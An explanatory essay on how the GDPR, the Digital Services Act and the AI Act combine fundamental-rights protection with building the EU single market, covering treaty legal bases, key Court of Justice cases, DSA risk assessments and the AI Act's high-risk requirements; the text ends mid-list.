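# Rights protection and market-building in EU digital regulation: the GDPR, the Digital Services Act and the AI Act

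## The three laws and their two aims

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Digital Services Act (DSA) and the AI Act are three of the main laws through which the European Union (EU) governs digital technology. The GDPR, adopted in 2016, covers what organisations may do with information about people. The DSA, adopted in 2022, covers how online services handle what their users post, share and sell. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers the sale and use of artificial intelligence systems. Companies outside the EU that serve people in it usually have to comply with these laws too.

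All three laws have the same two declared aims. The first is to protect fundamental rights, such as privacy and freedom of expression. The second is to create a single European digital market, where a company can follow one set of rules instead of 27 national ones.

### How the EU makes a regulation

All three laws are regulations, which take effect directly in every EU member country. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amended the AI Act, ends with the standard formula "binding in its entirety and directly applicable in all Member States". Someone in Lisbon or Tallinn can rely on a regulation in court without any Portuguese or Estonian statute. A directive, the other main kind of EU law, sets a result and leaves each country to pass its own statute to reach it, and those statutes tend to differ.

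The GDPR replaced a directive from 1995 largely for that reason. In recital 9 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2016), to give the GDPR its official number, the legislators conceded that the directive had not prevented "fragmentation", and that uneven protection could block the flow of data between countries and distort competition. (Recitals are the numbered paragraphs of reasoning that come before the articles of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but they create no duties of their own.)

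A regulation can still leave room for national law. Under the AI Act, for instance, member countries write their own penalty rules within EU-wide maximums and may adopt stricter laws than the Act's on systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features.

Three institutions make these laws. The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts the proposal and, with few exceptions, is the only body that may do so. The text then goes to the European Parliament, whose members are directly elected by citizens, and to the Council of the EU, which is made up of ministers from the national governments. Both can amend the text, and both must approve it. The procedure allows up to three readings, but most laws are settled in trilogues, closed meetings where negotiators for the Parliament and the Council work out a compromise text with the Commission taking part. The Parliament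 and the Council then each hold a formal vote on that text.

The AI Act took this route, and the process lasted a little over three years, according to dates from European Sources Online. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. The Council settled its position on 6 December 2022, and the Parliament followed on 14 June 2023. Their negotiators reached an informal deal on 9 December 2023. The Parliament endorsed it on 13 March 2024 and the Council on 21 May, and the two institutions signed the Act on 13 June.

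The process can go much faster. The Commission published the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to its digital laws, on 19 November 2025, and the part on AI became law in July 2026. According to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, by the law firm White & Case, legislators split that part from the rest so that the postponement of the deadlines for high-risk AI would take effect before the original ones arrived on 2 August. The package's proposed changes to the GDPR are still pending.

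The Court of Justice of the European Union, in Luxembourg, has the final say on what EU laws mean. Most questions come from national courts, which pause a case, ask the Court how to interpret a provision, and then must follow its answer. Companies can also ask the Court to review decisions that EU institutions take against them. Under the 2026 amendments to the AI Act, for example, the Court may cancel, reduce or increase a fine from the AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI. The Court can also strike down EU legislation. In April 2014, in *Digital Rights Ireland*, it invalidated a directive that had required telecoms companies to store records of practically everyone's calls and messages.

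### The Charter

The standard in that case was the Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union. Since December 2009 the Charter has had the same legal rank as the EU's founding treaties, so it overrides ordinary EU legislation, including the GDPR, the DSA and the AI Act. It binds the EU institutions, and member countries when they apply EU law. It mostly does not bind private companies directly, so these three laws matter in large part because they turn rights that people hold against public authorities into duties for businesses.

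Five of its articles come up again and again in digital law:

- Article 7 protects private and family life, the home and communications.
- Article 8 gives everyone a right to the protection of personal data. It is unusually detailed for a bill of rights. It requires fair processing for specified purposes, on the basis of consent or some other ground in law, and it requires an independent authority to check compliance.
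- Article 11 protects freedom of expression and information, which includes receiving ideas as well as voicing them.
- Article 16 recognises the freedom to conduct a business.
- Article 21 prohibits discrimination on grounds such as sex, ethnic origin, religion, disability, age and sexual orientation.

Article 16 differs from the other articles because it protects the freedom to conduct a business, so a platform that objects to a costly duty can invoke fundamental rights, just as its users can. Recital 3 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) also treats this freedom as a fundamental right, listing it alongside freedom of expression and non-discrimination among the rights that a well-run online environment should allow people to exercise.

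Charter rights can conflict with one another, and most of them can be limited. Under Article 52(1) of the Charter, a limit must be proportionate, meaning suitable for its purpose, necessary and not excessive, and it must leave the essence of the right intact.

Recent bans show how legislators use the test. Since 2 December 2026 the AI Act has prohibited AI systems that produce realistic nude or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, along with systems that produce child sexual abuse material. In recital 14 of the amending law, the European Union's legislators acknowledged that these bans interfere with freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business. They justified the interference by citing the bans' narrow scope and other people's rights, including dignity, privacy, data protection and non-discrimination. The ban on intimate images does not cover unrealistic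 or consensual images, and a company whose system has other purposes need only take "reasonable and adequate" measures against misuse. The legislators concluded that the bans are proportionate and respect the essence of Articles 11 and 16, but they were judging their own law, and the Court could disagree.

### What each law covers

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) binds controllers, who decide why and how to process personal data, and to a lesser degree processors, such as cloud hosts, that handle data on a controller's behalf. Personal data is any information about a person who can be identified, even indirectly, so it can include location trails and online identifiers as well as names. Processing covers nearly anything done with that data, from collection to erasure. A controller needs one of six lawful grounds to process personal data, of which consent is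 the best known. The GDPR applies to organisations established in the EU, wherever their servers are, and to organisations elsewhere that offer goods or services to people in the EU, even free of charge, or monitor their behaviour there. It does not cover purely private and household activity or the work of police and other authorities against crime. The GDPR has applied since 25 May 2018, and the maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

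The DSA applies to providers of intermediary services, which transmit, temporarily store or host information supplied by others. These include internet access providers, web hosts, social networks, online marketplaces and search engines. The law mostly regulates how these companies deal with illegal content, while other EU and national laws define what is illegal, from hate speech to counterfeit goods. The heaviest duties fall on platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the Commission has designated as "very large". Providers based outside the EU are also covered if their service has a "substantial connection" to it, for example many users in a member country or prices in its currency. Merely being accessible in Europe is not enough. The first designated services had to comply from late August 2023 and everyone else from 17 February 2024.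 Fines can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) binds mainly providers, who develop an AI system or place it on the market, and deployers, who use one professionally. Article 2, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*, also covers providers and deployers outside the EU if people use the system's output inside it. Duties rise with risk. According to the Council of the European Union, spam filters face no rules, chatbots must meet transparency duties, and high-risk systems, such as those for diagnosing disease or managing workers, must meet strict requirements before they reach the market, while some uses are banned outright. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, the kind that underlie chatbots. Under the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the first bans apply from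 2 February 2025, the rules for general-purpose models from 2 August 2025 and most of the remainder from 2 August 2026. The high-risk rules, which are the core of the Act, will start on 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. According to the amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 99*, a banned practice can bring a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and most other breaches up to €15 million or 3%. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts.

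### The two-pillar reading

On the two-pillar reading, EU digital law aims to implement fundamental rights and to build a European digital market. Evidence for this reading appears on the first page of each law.

The GDPR's full title names two aims, "the protection of natural persons" and the "free movement" of personal data, and Article 1 repeats both. Article 1(2) concerns fundamental rights, and Article 1(3) provides that the movement of personal data within the EU "shall be neither restricted nor prohibited" on data protection grounds. This means, for instance, that France cannot stop personal data from going to Ireland because French officials think Irish protection is too weak.

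The DSA's full title describes it as a regulation "on a Single Market For Digital Services" and doesn't mention rights. Rights appear in Article 1, which EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)825* (2022) reproduces. The article aims for a properly functioning internal market through common rules for a "safe, predictable and trusted online environment" with effective protection for Charter rights. The AI Act is similar. Its title refers to "harmonised rules", and its first article, published on the European Commission's website as *Article 1*, states the aim "to improve the functioning of the internal market" before the aim of a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights.

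Protecting people comes first in the GDPR's wording, while the market comes first in the Digital Services Act and the AI Act. This order is weak evidence of which aim ranks higher, because the wording partly reflects which treaty article gave the EU the power to pass each law.

The reasoning in the recitals is better evidence of how the two aims fit together, because it is nearly the same in all three laws. Countries had begun to protect people in different ways, or were about to. The DSA cites a growing number of national laws on illegal content and disinformation (recital 2), and the AI Act cites countries that had "already explored" AI rules of their own (recital 3). Such differences make it harder to do business across borders. A common EU rule removes them, so a single law can serve both aims by giving companies one set of rules and individuals the same protection throughout the EU.

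That argument is sound, but it shows only that the rules should be uniform, not how strict they should be. A lax rule that applied in all 27 countries would unify the market just as well as a strict one, and many companies would prefer it. The level of protection has to be justified by the aim of protecting rights. That aim can conflict with market-building, because stricter protection often costs businesses money or keeps them from using data they want. The conflict has become more pressing since 2024, as the EU has made competitiveness a priority and started to amend its digital laws to promote it. When a law cannot fully serve both aims, has the EU begun to let rights give way to the market, and should rights be weighed against the market at all?

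## How the treaties tie rights to the market

The GDPR, the DSA and the AI Act pair rights with the market partly because the EU's member countries have never given it a general power to legislate on fundamental rights. The EU may act only where they have given it power in the treaties. Under its Article 51(2), the Charter creates no new powers. It limits what EU legislators may do with the powers they already have, but they could not pass a general law on privacy or free expression based on the Charter alone.

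Every EU law needs a legal basis, a treaty article that gives the EU power to pass it. The two that matter most for digital law are Articles 114 and 16 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Article 114 lets the Parliament and the Council harmonise national laws, replacing differing rules with common ones, so that the internal market works better. Article 16, in force since December 2009, lets them make rules on personal data.

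### How a right becomes a trade problem

The recitals of all three laws cite differences in how national laws protect rights. A country with strict rules may keep products out, or stop data from leaving, when they would otherwise escape its protection. Article 114 lets the EU remove such obstacles with a common rule. When legislators choose how strict that rule should be, they also decide how far to protect the rights at stake, although the treaties gave them no separate power over them.

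Several European countries passed data protection laws before the EU did, because they worried about what governments and companies could do with computerised files. In 1983 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down parts of a census law and recognised a right of individuals to control information about themselves. Trade became a concern only because the national laws differed.

Article 114 is also convenient because it requires only a qualified majority in the Council, so no single government can block a proposal. In *Europe's Digital Constitution*, the law professor Anu Bradford (2023) argues that a law with two aims also has a political advantage, because it gives both supporters of regulation and supporters of free trade a reason to vote for it.

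In a chapter of Engel, Groussot and Petursson's *New Directions in Digitalisation* (2025), the legal scholar Annegret Engel examined 37 EU regulations and directives from the previous ten years that mention the digital single market. Sixteen of them, including the DSA, had Article 114 as their only legal basis, and four more combined it with another article. Engel objects that the treaties contain no "digital competence" and that Article 114 has become a default, used in place of more specific powers. She would often prefer Article 352, which fills gaps in the EU's powers but requires every government to agree, though she concedes that 27 vetoes make it impractical for fast-moving technology. Her objection is about consent, because a government outvoted under Article 114 is bound by a law it never accepted, in a field it may have considered its own.

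### The limit set in Tobacco Advertising

The Court of Justice set a limit on this technique in a case about a 1998 EU directive that banned nearly all tobacco advertising and sponsorship. The treaty expressly ruled out harmonising national health laws, so the legislators relied on the internal market article (then 100a, now 114). Germany sued, arguing that the directive was a health measure that did nothing for trade. It pointed out that point-of-sale advertising, the one form still allowed, made up only 2% of the industry's advertising spending.

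In *Germany v Parliament and Council* (2000), better known as *Tobacco Advertising*, the Court of Justice annulled the whole directive. It held that the article does not confer "a general power to regulate the internal market". A measure must genuinely aim to improve how that market works. Differences between national laws and an abstract risk that they will obstruct trade are not enough. The EU may act against future obstacles, but only if they are likely and the measure is designed to prevent them. If the aim is to remove distortions of competition, the distortions must be appreciable, since otherwise the EU's powers would be practically unlimited.

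The judges then found that a ban on tobacco advertising in the press would have been lawful, because magazines and newspapers cross borders and countries were tightening their advertising rules, which made obstacles to trade probable. But the directive also covered posters, cinema spots, and parasols and ashtrays in hotels and cafés, where a ban in no way helped trade. It also let countries adopt stricter rules of their own and did not guarantee free movement for products that met the EU standard, so a country could still have stopped a magazine that complied with the directive at its border.

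The Court of Justice rejected Germany's argument that the market article was unavailable because the directive's "centre of gravity" was health. That matters more for digital law than the annulment does. The Court held that once a measure meets the market conditions, health protection may be "a decisive factor in the choices to be made". The legal core of the two-pillar reading is the same reasoning applied to fundamental rights. The EU can legislate because the measure meets the market conditions, and protecting rights may then be decisive in choosing what the law contains.

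The substitution isn't perfect. The judges relied on treaty clauses requiring legislators to aim for a high level of health protection. Article 114(3) still has such a clause, which also covers safety, the environment and consumers, but not fundamental rights. The Charter, which became binding nine years after the judgment, makes up for much of that omission because legislators must respect it whatever legal basis they use.

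The limit is not very tight in practice. In December 2006 the Court upheld a narrower tobacco advertising directive against a second German challenge. Slater, in *Scope of EC harmonising powers revisited*, a comment on another tobacco case, notes that critics have often called both the EU's use of the article and the Court's rulings on it too liberal.

The DSA would probably pass the test easily because the obstacles already existed. Bradford recounts that countries had begun to adopt conflicting hate speech laws and to enforce them against companies abroad. The AI Act is a harder case. When the Commission proposed it, the legislators could point mostly to rules that countries were exploring, so its market argument was a prediction. That prediction was reasonable given how the same governments had acted on data and online content, and the Court requires only that future obstacles be likely.

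### Data protection outgrows the market

The 1995 Data Protection Directive, which the GDPR replaced, was based on the internal market article. Granger and Irion (2018), in *The right to the protection of personal data*, describe its official purpose as easing the movement of personal data across borders, but add that human rights shaped it from the beginning. The directive stated in its second recital that data-processing systems "are designed to serve man" and must respect people's rights, notably privacy. Its Article 1 had the same two-part structure as Article 1 of the GDPR. The first paragraph required member states to protect the right to privacy, and the second forbade them to use that protection as a reason to restrict the flow of data between them.

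It was unclear whether the directive, as a market law, covered uses of data that had nothing to do with the market. The Court considered this question in *Österreichischer Rundfunk* (2003). An Austrian law required public bodies, including the national broadcaster, to report the names and pay of employees who earned above a certain amount, so that the state's audit office could publish them. The audit office and the Austrian government argued that the directive didn't apply, because publishing Austrian salaries had no real connection with anyone's freedom to work in another country.

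The Court of Justice disagreed. It held that a law based on the market article must improve the market as a whole, but need not be linked to cross-border movement in every situation it covers. Any personal data can move between countries, and a case-by-case test would make it unclear when the directive applied. The Court also held that the directive must be interpreted in the light of fundamental rights, even though it described the free movement of data as the directive's "principal aim". A market law could therefore protect an employee in a purely domestic dispute with a public authority.

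Later that year the Court went further. Bodil Lindqvist, a volunteer in a Swedish parish, had made web pages at home for people preparing for confirmation. They described 18 of her colleagues in a mildly humorous way and mentioned that one had injured her foot and was working part-time. A Swedish court fined her 4,000 kronor, about €450. In *Criminal proceedings against Bodil Lindqvist* (2003), the Court of Justice held that the directive covered her pages and that the foot injury was health data, which has special protection. Her activity was far removed from commerce, but the judges did not exempt it for being charitable or religious. They did tell national courts to balance privacy against her freedom of expression.

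Orla Lynskey (2013), in *From market-making tool to fundamental right*, argues that the Court loosened the directive's ties to the market in this way while putting increasing weight on rights. The directive had two potentially conflicting objectives, and nobody had settled how they related. She thinks this led to an "identity crisis" in data protection policy and to possible doubts about whether the directive was valid. The doubts about validity follow from *Tobacco Advertising*, because a power to build markets seems an odder basis for a law the more that law looks like a rights law.

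The treaties changed in December 2009, when the Charter's right to data protection became binding and Article 16 gave the EU an explicit power to legislate on the subject. Granger and Irion describe data protection as changing as a result from a market-building tool into a core fundamental right, and they find that the Court gave visibly more weight to protecting individuals. In 2015, for example, it struck down Safe Harbour, a Commission decision under which companies sent personal data to the United States. The GDPR, adopted the following year, is based on Article 16 and does not need Article 114.

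The GDPR kept the ban on restricting data flows in nearly the same terms as the 1995 directive, even though the treaty had by then given data protection its own legal basis. This is good evidence for the two-pillar reading, since the legislators no longer needed market language to justify the law. It is not conclusive, because Article 16(2), which provides that legal basis, itself pairs the protection of individuals with "the free movement of such data". On a literal reading, the article mentions protection only where EU bodies and member countries process data, so rules for private companies rest partly on the free-movement half.

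### Three first articles compared

Besides shaping the wording of the opening articles, the legal basis affects how much each law leaves to national parliaments.

| | GDPR | DSA | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Article 16 | Article 114 | Articles 16 and 114 |
| Purpose in Article 1 | Protecting people and keeping data moving, each with its own paragraph | A working market for online intermediaries, with effective protection of Charter rights | A working market and wider use of trustworthy AI, with a high level of protection for health, safety and rights |
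| Limit on national rules | No restriction on data flows within the EU on data protection grounds | No extra requirements on matters the DSA covers | No restriction on developing, selling or using AI systems unless the Act allows it |
| Room left to countries | Extra conditions for genetic, biometric and health data; specific rules for employees' data | Deciding what content is illegal, where EU law does not | Stricter laws on remote biometric identification; rules more favourable to workers |

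The GDPR sets out the limit on national rules in Article 1. The DSA and the AI Act state it only in their recitals, but it still has legal force because an EU regulation takes precedence over national law on the matters it covers.

Article 16 supports only a small part of the AI Act. Recital 3 ties it to the rules on three police uses of AI: identifying people remotely by their bodily features, sorting them into categories by those features, and assessing the risk that someone will commit a crime. The rest of the Act is based on Article 114. The division makes sense after *Tobacco Advertising*, because stopping a police force from scanning faces in a crowd does little to help trade, as was true of the ban on cigarette brands on ashtrays in that case.

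The choice also affects where the rules apply. Denmark has an opt-out from EU cooperation in policing and criminal justice, so the parts of the Act that rest on Article 16 do not bind its police in that field. Nor do they bind Ireland where it has not joined the relevant form of cooperation.

Article 114 is the basis for bans such as the one on social scoring, where a system rates people by their behaviour and the rating leads to unfair treatment. These bans are probably closer to a ban on tobacco advertisements in magazines than to one on ashtrays, although a ban leaves nothing to trade. One AI system can have many uses, and if each country had its own list of forbidden ones, the system could not be sold everywhere on the same terms. A common list lets the product circulate, as a common ban on tobacco advertisements would have done for the press.

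### A floor that is also a ceiling

When the EU fully harmonises rules, it sets both the minimum a country must require and the maximum it may require on the matters the law covers. Protecting rights through market law in this way prevents countries from requiring stronger protection on those matters, though the term "harmonised protection" can suggest that the EU sets only a minimum.

The point was already present in *Lindqvist*. The Court of Justice allowed countries to extend their data protection laws to areas outside the directive's scope. Within that scope, however, national measures had to respect the directive's balance between the free movement of data and private life, which a country could upset by protecting privacy too much as well as too little.

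The directive, like the GDPR today, let controllers process data without consent if they had a legitimate interest that the person's rights did not override. Spain also required the data to appear already in sources open to the public. Associations of credit and marketing companies challenged this condition, and in *ASNEF* (2011) the Court held that a country could not add requirements to the directive's lawful grounds, so Spain could not give people more protection than the EU had chosen.

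The AI Act has the same effect on products. A government could not, for example, require a public body to inspect all software that scores loan applicants before companies could sell it, because the Act already treats credit scoring as high-risk and lets providers assess their own systems. Article 114 lets a country introduce a stricter rule after harmonisation, but not on the grounds of protecting privacy or preventing discrimination. The country needs new scientific evidence about the environment or the working environment, a problem specific to that country, and the Commission's approval.

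Engel expects national parliaments to lose much of their capacity to legislate on digital matters in this way, since they share power over the internal market with the EU and may use it only to the extent that the EU has not. There is a good case for accepting that loss, because people in countries with weak laws gain protection that their own parliaments might never have given them, and a company cannot escape it by moving to the most lenient country. But protection then depends heavily on the level that the EU chooses. If the EU lowers it, protection falls in all 27 countries, and a parliament that objects can make up the difference only where EU law allows.

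### Which aim is in charge?

Scholars agree that the EU's digital laws aim both to protect rights and to build the single market, but they disagree about which aim is primary. In the best-known account, Bradford treats these laws as a "digital constitution", in the loose sense of rules that express a society's basic values, and finds that they aim primarily to strengthen the rights of individuals and of society as a whole. The digital single market is one of four pillars in her account, alongside fundamental rights, democracy, and fairness and redistribution. She writes that most EU regulations have "dual objectives", and that the single market lets the EU act where it would otherwise lack the power.

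Her account is persuasive about where the content of the rules comes from, since a wish for uniform rules cannot explain why the GDPR gives people a right to see their data. She is less convincing on the market, to which she gives about two of her sixty-odd pages. She treats it as an "uncontested legal basis", though governments and scholars have contested it for decades. She also presents it mostly as something that helps rights, but in *ASNEF* it restricted them.

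Other European legal scholars, who write about digital constitutionalism, share much of Bradford's outlook but are more concerned with how judges should read the laws. They argue that large platforms now hold power over people that resembles the power of governments, so courts should interpret the GDPR in light of the constitutional values behind it, above all dignity and autonomy. They think a fuller reading of the existing rules would improve protection more than new rules would.

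The case law from *Österreichischer Rundfunk* onwards supports this approach, but it works best where a text is open to more than one reading. If legislators clearly reduce a protection, a judge cannot restore it through interpretation and can only find that the change violates the Charter. Defenders of the approach also have to explain why a constitution for individuals should contain a rule that forbids countries to protect them better.

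Mei and Sag (2025), in *The Illusion of Rights-Based AI Regulation*, reject the rights-driven account altogether. They argue that EU institutions use rights as "rhetorical cover" for managing risk and keeping a union of many states stable. They write that European states have tried since the Peace of Westphalia in 1648 to stop any one of them from growing too strong, and that a technology as powerful as AI revives this old fear. They also compare EU and US rules in five fields, including data privacy, healthcare and employment. They dispute the assumption that other democracies should copy the EU because its rules embody rights, but they do not claim that the American approach is better.

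Talk of rights proves little about legislators' motives. Legislators who rely on Article 114 have to present their law as good for the market, and those bound by the Charter have to present it as good for rights, so both kinds of language would appear whatever the legislators privately wanted. The historical argument, based on the fear that one state will dominate its neighbours, explains a preference for common rules better than it explains the particular rights in them.

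More importantly, a right can have legal force whatever the motive behind it. The Court struck down the data retention directive, a security measure, in 2014, and it also struck down Safe Harbour, which served transatlantic trade. If rights were merely a cover for stability, one would expect those laws to have survived. Mei and Sag could fairly reply that their argument concerns the people who write the rules rather than the judges. But that narrows their claim considerably, because anyone who writes a new rule has to expect those judges to review it.

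Lynskey's account fits the evidence best, though she wrote about a directive that is no longer in force. Rights protection and market-building can conflict, and the texts do not rank them. Article 16 has removed most of the doubt about whether the EU may legislate on data protection, but it does not settle which objective takes priority. The same question now arises under the DSA and the AI Act, where the market is the main legal basis. The other accounts could be tested by what legislators do when protection becomes expensive. If rights drive the law, legislators should keep the protection and look for savings elsewhere, but if rights are a tool for stability, they should give up some protection once a weak economy looks like the greater risk.

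## Three ways of turning rights into duties on companies

How much protection legislators could give up depends on what the three laws require of companies. The GDPR gives people rights they can enforce against whoever uses their data. The DSA mainly prescribes procedures for handling content, and makes the largest platforms assess the harm their services may cause. The AI Act treats a threat to rights as a defect that the manufacturer must fix before the product goes on sale, much as older EU laws treat a faulty lift or a toxic toy.

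### The GDPR: rights against whoever uses the data

The GDPR's duties apply whenever a controller processes personal data, however harmless the purpose. They cover a dentist's appointment system as well as a social network's advertising system.

Article 5 of the GDPR sets out the principles for processing personal data. A controller must process data lawfully, fairly and openly. It may collect data only for specified purposes and may not reuse it in ways incompatible with those purposes. It must hold no more data than it needs, keep it accurate and secure, and stop storing it in identifiable form once the purpose no longer requires that. It must also be able to demonstrate compliance, so a company that has kept no record of its reasoning will have difficulty if an authority asks for one.

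The controller also needs one of the six lawful grounds in Article 6: the person's consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, or a legitimate interest. Legitimate interest gives businesses the most room and can cover fraud prevention and direct marketing. The company first judges whether the person's rights override its interest, but an authority or a court can reassess this.

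The GDPR gives sensitive data stronger protection than other personal data. Article 9 prohibits processing data on health, ethnicity, religion, sexual orientation and a few other matters unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. A company's legitimate interest is not one of the exceptions.

The GDPR also lets people ask a controller what data it holds about them, get a copy, have mistakes corrected, and in some cases have the data erased or moved to another service. They can object to certain uses and can generally refuse to be subject to decisions with serious effects that a machine makes alone. The controller normally has one month to respond and may not charge for it. Some of these rights are absolute, such as the right to object to direct marketing, which the company must then stop. Others have limits, so nobody can make a newspaper erase an accurate report simply by invoking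 the GDPR. The right to move data also serves the market by making it easier for customers to leave for a competitor.

Under Article 77 of the GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016), anyone can complain to a data protection authority, in particular where they live or work or where the alleged breach happened. The authority can fine a company and order it to change or stop what it is doing. A person unhappy with the authority's decision can challenge it in court. People can also sue the controller without waiting for a regulator, and claim compensation for harm, including distress and financial loss.

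### The DSA: procedures for everyone, yearly checks for the largest

The DSA starts from an immunity. Under Article 6, a hosting service is not liable for illegal content stored by its users as long as it does not know about the content, or quickly removes or blocks it after finding out. Article 8 forbids governments to make hosts monitor everything they carry. The immunity serves the market, because hardly anyone could run a large platform if they were liable for every post from the moment of upload. It also serves free expression, because a company facing that liability would delete anything that might be illegal.

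The immunity does not remove that temptation entirely. Once someone has complained about a post, keeping it up carries a legal risk, while the platform loses almost nothing by deleting a lawful post. Much of the DSA's procedure is meant to counteract this imbalance.

Every host must let people report illegal content (Article 16). The law treats a host as knowing about illegal content if a careful company could tell from the report, without a detailed legal examination, that the content is illegal. If the host removes or demotes a post, or suspends an account, because the content is illegal or breaks the host's own rules, it must give the user reasons, including the law or rule it relied on and whether it used automated tools (Article 17).

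Platforms other than small ones must also offer a free internal appeal for at least six months, and they may not let software alone decide appeals. Users can take the dispute to a certified outside body, whose decision does not bind the platform, or to a court. They can also complain to a national authority and claim compensation for losses caused by a breach of the DSA. These rules entitle users to an explanation and a review of the decision, but not to have a lawful post restored, although platforms must have due regard to fundamental rights when they enforce their rules.

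For very large platforms and search engines the DSA adds a yearly cycle of assessment, mitigation and audit. Under Article 34, in the text published by the Council of the EU, the company must assess the "systemic risks" that arise from its service in four areas:

- the spread of illegal content;
- negative effects on Charter rights, including dignity, privacy, data protection, free expression, non-discrimination and children's rights;
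- negative effects on public debate, elections and public security;
- negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health, minors and people's physical and mental well-being.

The company must assess foreseeable effects as well as actual ones, so the duty applies even if no one has been harmed. It must examine how its recommendation algorithms, moderation, terms and conditions, advertising and data practices affect each risk, and repeat the assessment before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks.

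Article 35 then requires mitigation that is reasonable, proportionate and effective. It lists options such as redesigning a feature, testing an algorithm, speeding up moderation or checking users' ages, but leaves the choice to the company. The company must also consider how its measures will affect rights. Faster removal of hate speech may also take down lawful speech, and age checks that protect children reduce adults' privacy. *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025), a study of online advertising, gives the example of a platform that may have to act against advertisements that spread disinformation, but also correct its own moderation of advertisements if that harms free expression.

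The platform must also pay for an independent audit once a year under Article 37. According to the Council of the EU, the audit covers the platform's duties under the DSA and any commitments it has made in codes of conduct. The EU's detailed audit rules require the auditor to have a "high, but not absolute" level of confidence that it has missed no misstatements. If the result is not positive, the platform has a month to explain how it will follow the recommendations, or why it will not. *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) describes how the cycle produces a report by the platform and another by the auditor, with versions of both available to the public.

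### What researchers have found in the risk assessments

The DSA does not prescribe a method for assessing risks to rights. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) reviewed risk reports that eight platforms released between August 2024 and January 2025. It found no regulatory guidance on method, and each platform used its own approach, except that Facebook and Instagram, which belong to the same company, shared one. Readers therefore can't tell whether a platform that reports a low risk is safer than its rivals or assessed its risks less thoroughly.

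*Click, Branch, Audit* (Sekwenz, Winkler and colleagues, 2026) traces the same gap to the law. The DSA does not specify how to carry out the assessment, which rights to prioritise or which indicators would reliably show that a right has been harmed, and no case law yet settles these questions. This also weakens the audits, because auditors without a shared standard have to rely heavily on the method the platform chose.

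As a solution, Sekwenz and colleagues propose a decision tree. An assessor divides the platform into parts, such as its recommendation system, and asks who might be vulnerable in relation to each part. The assessor then follows the steps of a proportionality test, recording which right is affected, how serious the interference is and whether it could be justified. Sekwenz and colleagues borrow from earlier work on data protection the distinction between a violation of a right, which is a yes-or-no legal conclusion, and an interference, which a company can estimate because it comes in degrees. For example, an engineer can count how many lawful posts a filter removes and measure how long they stay down, but cannot rule that the filter violates freedom of expression.

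The researchers developed the toolkit in three workshops with 4, 11 and 20 experts, using scenarios about two invented users. This is a reasonable way to check whether people can follow the steps, but it does not test whether using the toolkit would reveal harms missing from the platforms' own reports.

*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) raises the more basic problem that the DSA "controversially" presupposes that Charter rights apply between platforms and their users. Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2025) explain why this is uncertain in *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act*. The Court of Justice has accepted that people can rely directly on a few Charter rights, including non-discrimination and the right to an effective remedy, but not on workers' right to information and consultation. It is unclear whether they can rely directly on most of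 the others, including freedom of expression.

This objection is weaker than it looks, because Article 34 requires a platform to examine how its service affects people's rights, and legislators are free to impose such a duty by ordinary law. It does not let a user sue a platform for violating the Charter. The proportionality test is hard to apply to companies in practice because it was designed for public authorities, which have to act in the public interest. It is much less clear which of a company's aims could justify interfering with a right, and whether profit is one of them.

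Enforcement has been easier where the duties are more specific. Sekwenz and colleagues mention a €120 million fine on X for misleading "verified account" signals and for shortcomings in its advertising archive and in researchers' access to data. A regulator can establish such breaches without deciding how much weight to give a right. One fine is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the view that the DSA's vaguest duties will be the hardest to enforce.

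Common standards may develop over time, because Article 35 requires the board of national DSA authorities, working with the Commission, to publish a yearly report on the main risks and the best ways to reduce them. MLex reported the first one in *EU report maps big platforms' systemic risks under Digital Services Act*.

### The AI Act: rights as a product requirement

The AI Act's method comes from EU laws on products such as toys, lifts and medical devices. Those laws set general safety requirements, leave the detail to technical standards and allow a product that meets the requirements to be sold everywhere in the EU. As Lewis and colleagues point out, the AI Act extends this scheme from health and safety to fundamental rights.

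The legislators weighed a few practices themselves and banned them. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the amended list, which includes AI that manipulates people or exploits their vulnerabilities in ways likely to cause significant harm, social scoring, and databases of faces built by scraping the internet indiscriminately. The list also includes software that predicts crimes solely from someone's profile or personality, and software that infers a person's race, politics or sexual orientation from bodily features.

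Several bans have exceptions. An employer may not use AI to read workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Police may use AI to identify people in real time in public places only to find certain victims or missing people, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to locate suspects in listed serious crimes. They need prior approval from a court or an independent authority. In an emergency, they can start without approval if they apply for it within 24 hours, but they must delete the results if the request is rejected.

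The AI Act's most detailed rules concern high-risk AI systems. Some of these are safety components of products that already need outside inspection. Others are meant for uses the Act lists as sensitive, such as hiring, grading exams and deciding who gets credit. A system with a listed use is exempt if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but a system that profiles people is never exempt. The provider decides whether the exemption applies, and must document its reasons and register the system.

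The requirements for high-risk systems are in Articles 9 to 15, set out in the Council of the EU's text:

- **Risk management (Article 9).** The provider must identify risks to health, safety and rights throughout the system's life, and reduce them until it judges the remaining risk "acceptable".
- **Data (Article 10).** Training and test data must be relevant and sufficiently representative, and the provider must check it for bias.
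- **Records (Articles 11 and 12).** The provider must write technical documentation, and the system must log its own operation automatically.
- **Instructions (Article 13).** Deployers must learn how accurate the system is, what its limits are and which risks are foreseeable.
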